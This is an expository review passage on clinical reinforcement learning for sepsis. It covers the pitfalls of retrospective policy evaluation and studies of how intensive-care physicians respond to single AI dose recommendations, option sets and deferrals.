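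A large data set doesn't solve these problems. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for drugs that prevent blood clots, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, not intensive-care patients with sepsis. The effective sample was 0.21 per cent of the data, so the study relied on fitted Q-evaluation. With a standard reward, the estimated gain was 0.0069 and barely significant (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward raised it to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which a reader could easily take for strong evidence. Scoring policies by their own action values, as some studies do, gave results 5 to 131 times larger than fitted Q-evaluation did.

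Fitted Q-evaluation can fail when it uses the same distorted records as the policy. Ren and Liao argue that it cannot detect a policy that has learned to copy the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients. In studies they cite, the share of deceased intensive-care patients who had life support withdrawn ranged from 0 to 84 per cent. Policies trained on different hospitals' records could therefore differ greatly, yet each might score well when evaluated on its own hospital's records.

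To measure such errors, researchers need to know how a policy really performs. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, used a simulator with 30 virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes. They trained policies on simulated records and ran them on the virtual patients. When the records were divided into four-hour blocks, all the policies trained on them did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the records. But fitted Q-evaluation on records divided into two- or four-hour blocks predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on records that kept the original timing of decisions.

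Grouping records into blocks of time can make cause and effect look reversed. A clinician may raise the insulin dose because blood glucose has jumped, but if both events fall in the same block, the dose can appear to have caused the jump. In real intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70 per cent of the cases where a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it shared a block. The simulator is simpler than a patient with sepsis, and its decision times were random, so the size of the error may differ in sepsis studies. But most of those studies use four-hour blocks for both training and evaluation, and have no simulator to reveal a similar mistake. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation, two used a simulator, and only three tested their policies prospectively in people.

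## What do clinicians do with a set of options or with no recommendation?

Retrospective evaluations of treatment sets assume that clinicians will choose from the set. To check this, researchers have to show clinicians advice and record what they prescribe. Four studies did so with intensive-care clinicians and sepsis cases. Two recommended a single dose, one added a ranked list of alternatives, and one compared a single recommendation with lists of options. None tested deferral.

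### Doctors who see one recommended dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to review real patients' records on a computer and prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the AI Clinician's dose, the same dose with a simple explanation, or a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients.

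Doctors who saw the AI's dose prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 mL per hour from those of doctors who had no advice. Adding an explanation made no real difference to this figure (85 mL per hour). For doctors who saw a chart of other doctors' doses, the difference was 70 mL per hour, which was not statistically significant. These are absolute differences between groups, so chance alone would produce some difference. Decisions took about 80 seconds whatever the doctors saw.

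The chart was the closest thing in this study to a set of options, because it showed a range and left the choice to the doctor. But it described past practice, not the doses that were acceptable under a policy. The researchers point out that the AI gave its dose without a range or confidence bounds, and that doctors might have followed it more closely if it had included an estimate of certainty.

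In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher who played the nurse. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had made up the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. In a pilot, doctors agreed with these labels 93 per cent of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

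The physicians then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones, so about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones would have gone ahead. The paper's headline figure of 92 per cent also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40 per cent before any advice to 57 per cent after unsafe advice.

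Eye tracking of half of the physicians showed that they looked longer at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe. They did not look more at the explanations, one of which described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. They also did not look back at the patient's monitor and chart more than they did after safe advice.

Most physicians can evidently catch an extreme dose. A set of options is more likely to contain a subtler mistake, such as a treatment that saves five fewer of every 100 patients, which nobody can detect at the bedside.

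### Accepting part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the fluid and vasopressor for four patients from MIMIC-IV. The advice came from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, and the researchers chose moments when it disagreed with usual practice. The clinicians saw no advice for the first patient, a text recommendation for the second, and a recommendation with an explanation for the third. For the fourth, they also saw five treatments ranked by estimated value, with colours showing how often clinicians had used each one.

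Clinicians agreed with the AI's first choice about as often when they saw ranked alternatives as when they saw other types of advice. They agreed about 42 per cent of the time with every type of advice and 33 per cent with none, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions per display. The ranked alternatives made cases seem about one point harder on a seven-point scale than no advice did, but the displays always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the ratings.

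In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice, three either accepted it whole or rejected it, and two followed at least part of it every time. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They accepted the fluid but not the vasopressor, changed the amount, or postponed one of the drugs to see how the patient responded to the other.

Negotiation is a problem for sets made of complete dose combinations. If a policy offers two pairs of doses and the clinician gives the fluid from one pair but delays its vasopressor, the patient may receive a treatment outside the set, which the set's guarantee doesn't cover. A set that groups neighbouring fluid levels could also offer several doses that are all too small to matter to a clinician. In this model, the third of five fluid levels was 75 mL over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her".

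Showing how often clinicians had used each treatment also influenced some choices. One participant had planned to restart a vasopressor but gave fluid after seeing how few other clinicians had restarted one. Several participants objected to this information because it could steer novices towards common mistakes. Eleven of the 24 said they would want bedside information that the AI did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs.

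### A randomised trial of lists

In their 2026 trial, Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned 228 American critical-care physicians to one of three types of AI advice: one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician treated four to six patients, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per patient, and received no advice for one patient chosen at random. The physicians could always choose a treatment the AI had not listed. Five sepsis experts had scored every treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient.

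| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid, but their lead over those given options to consider could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

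A later analysis of the choices suggests that lists protected physicians from bad advice less well than single recommendations did, although the researchers had expected lists to help by leaving more room for judgement. When a single recommendation was poor, many physicians picked a neighbouring treatment on the grid, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, which was often optimal. Physicians given a list moved towards the listed treatments by a similar amount whether the list was good or poor. The researchers think that a single recommendation takes less effort to read and leaves more attention for the patient. They planned this analysis only after collecting the data, so the explanation needs another test.

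The trial also shows that real choices can differ greatly from those that retrospective evaluations assume. Physicians given a set of options chose a listed treatment in only 38.5 per cent of decisions.

The study did not test a good set-valued policy. The options were the treatments with the lowest estimated mortality, whether or not the differences mattered, and the researchers had picked complex cases in which the model tends to do badly. The estimates were also weak. Physicians given a single recommendation read that it was based on 100 similar patients, but the model split those patients among up to 12 treatments, an average of about eight each. A list of treatments that hundreds of similar patients had received might have worked better.

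### Does the number of options matter?

The number of options offered may influence the choice even when all of them are equally good. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 402 American physicians, who made one-off decisions outside intensive care without AI advice. The physicians could keep to an existing plan, such as an opioid for back pain, or switch to an anti-inflammatory drug. The researchers chose drugs with similar benefits and risks.

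Physicians switched in 44.0 per cent of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62.1 per cent when they saw two or more. In the opioid case, 30.5 per cent switched with one alternative, and 55 to 59 per cent switched with two, three or four. If physicians had picked at random from all the options, the share who switched would have kept rising, from 50 per cent with one alternative to 80 per cent with four. The researchers suggest that physicians may group similar drugs together and treat the number of drugs in a group as an implied recommendation.

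If the same happens in sepsis care, a set with three fluid volumes and one dose of norepinephrine could push clinicians towards fluid just because it appears three times. Showing "fluid, 250 to 1,000 mL" as one option would avoid this. The trial did not test such a display, and a doctor treating back pain has more time to think than one treating septic shock.

### When people must choose from the set

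The best results for sets come from the wildfire game of Straitouri and colleagues. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles, some on fire. At each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread to neighbouring tiles. Burning tiles outside the set appear faded, and the player cannot select them.

Each action has a score from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and every action except the best receives a small random bonus. The set includes every action whose score is then within a chosen margin of the best. With a margin of 0.1, an action that scores 0.93 is always included. One that scores 0.89 is included only if its bonus is at least 0.01, which happens about a third of the time. The bonus makes results change smoothly as the margin changes, so the researchers needed fewer games to find the best margin, which was around 0.1.

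Players given sets did about 30 per cent better than players alone and 2 per cent better than the algorithm alone. If players alone lost 100 tiles to fire, the algorithm would lose about 72 and players given sets about 70. Nearly all of the improvement over playing alone therefore came from the algorithm, and human choice added a little more.

A hospital could expect a similar gain only if its algorithm were much better than its clinicians. In the complex cases of the 2026 sepsis trial, always following the algorithm would have led to fewer optimal choices than the physicians made without it. The algorithm in the game also had complete information about the forest, whereas a sepsis policy has no direct information from the bedside. The researchers call it a toy game and question how far the result generalises. The result does show that people can improve on a strong algorithm's performance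 without having to judge when to trust it.

The rule for building the sets would need changing too. Suppose three treatments have values of 90, 89 and 88. Rescaling turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0, and a margin of 0.1 keeps only the best, although the three are nearly tied. If a fourth treatment has a value of −100, the first three score 1, 0.99 and 0.99, and all three stay in the set. The clinician would learn about the near-tie only when a much worse treatment was also available.

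### When the set leaves out the right treatment

Forcing people to choose from a set can harm them or their patients if the set excludes an answer they would have found alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure this as the share of cases that a person would get right alone but wrong with the set. They studied classification, where each case has one correct answer. Under an assumption explained below, the measure is

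harm = P(right alone, and the set excludes the right answer)

Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment and clinicians must choose from the set:

| | Set includes the best treatment | Set excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right alone | 56 | 4 |
| Clinician wrong alone | 34 | 6 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, clinicians alone choose the best treatment for 60. The system then gives them a set of options for each patient, and 90 of these sets contain the best treatment, which meets a common coverage target. Four of the 60 patients lose the best treatment because their sets exclude it, so the harm is 4 per cent. Of the 40 patients clinicians would otherwise have got wrong, 34 have sets that contain the best treatment. If clinicians choose it for 20 of them, the total rises from 60 to 76. Neither the coverage figure nor the average improvement reveals the four patients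 who were harmed.

The formula assumes that a smaller set never makes someone miss the right answer if the set still includes it. Nobody can check this, because the same person cannot decide the same case twice under identical conditions. A weaker assumption is that smaller sets which include the right answer do not lower people's average success. Researchers can test this assumption in an experiment, but it gives only a range for the harm. In the example, some of the 56 patients could also lose the right treatment, as long as at least as many of the 34 gained it, so the harm could be anywhere from 4 to 38 per cent.

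Straitouri and colleagues use these formulas to find set sizes that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. In tests with real human predictions, they found that limiting harm can reduce accuracy.

Nobody knows the best treatment for each patient with sepsis, but the experts' scores in the 2026 trial offer a rough substitute. Without advice, physicians made a choice that was optimal by those scores in 47.1 per cent of decisions, but they chose one of the AI's options to consider in only about 16 per cent. So in at least 31 per cent of decisions, their choice was optimal but not on the AI's list. A binding list would have ruled out those choices, although some lists contained another optimal treatment.

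Advice can sway clinicians even when they are free to ignore it. In three of the trial's six cases, the list of options to avoid included a treatment that the experts rated highly. Physicians who saw these lists chose the treatments on them 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent for physicians without advice. A policy could likewise steer clinicians away from a good treatment whenever it wrongly flags or prunes one.

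### What could a deferral mean?

A deferral is also a message, and clinicians need to know how to read it. A policy might make no recommendation for a patient in septic shock in at least three situations, each of which calls for a different response:

| Situation | What the screen could show | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The treatments work about equally well | "Similar survival in 2,000 patients on each treatment" | Choose by side effects, preference or equipment |
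| The records contain too little data | "Only ten similar patients on each treatment" | Rely on examination, guidelines and colleagues |
| The patient is in danger under every treatment | "High estimated risk of death with all options" | Reassess at once and call for senior help |

A blank screen could mean a shortage of data, a tie between treatments, danger, or a lost connection to the patient's data. A clinician who mistakes a shortage of data for a tie could choose carelessly, and one who mistakes a tie for danger would take up a senior colleague's time unnecessarily.

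Comments from the 2026 trial suggest that physicians read the same display differently. Four physicians, three of whom had seen options to consider, took the advice to mean there was no right answer. Others who saw options were confused or frustrated by the choice, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Comments were optional, so they don't show how common each reading was.

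The cases without advice in that trial are the closest these studies come to a deferral. But the researchers withheld the advice at random, so the physicians could infer nothing about the patient from its absence. A real system defers on selected patients, and clinicians may respond by thinking harder, calling a colleague or ignoring the system. Researchers could study these responses by showing some clinicians a blank screen and others a deferral with its reason, for the same patients.

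A clinician who is used to seeing warnings may also assume that a patient without one is safe. That would be a serious mistake with dead-end flags, which missed most of the dying patients.

There is little evidence on workload, and most of it concerns lists. In the 2026 trial, eight physicians commented that the advice added to their burden, and all of them had seen options to consider or avoid. However, ease-of-use ratings did not differ between the groups. The simulations and case studies also leave out much of what makes intensive care tiring. Festor and colleagues note that their simulated ward lacked real time pressure and competing demands, and that physicians made one decision per patient without seeing how the patient responded. A display that seems annoying in a simulation could be unusable when a physician is caring for several unstable patients.

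A policy that defers can still provide information. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using several designs. In one, the physician selected a treatment plan and saw the patient's estimated risk of later needing a second-line drug, along with how often clinicians had used that plan for similar patients. Physicians valued such information when it suited their current goals and added to what they already knew.

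Showing clinicians the estimated risk of each treatment could work well for a tie, where the estimates are reliable and the clinician wants to compare side effects. If the policy defers because it has data on only ten similar patients, a risk calculated from those ten would bring back the false precision that deferring was meant to avoid. It would then be more useful to show the number of patients than the risk.
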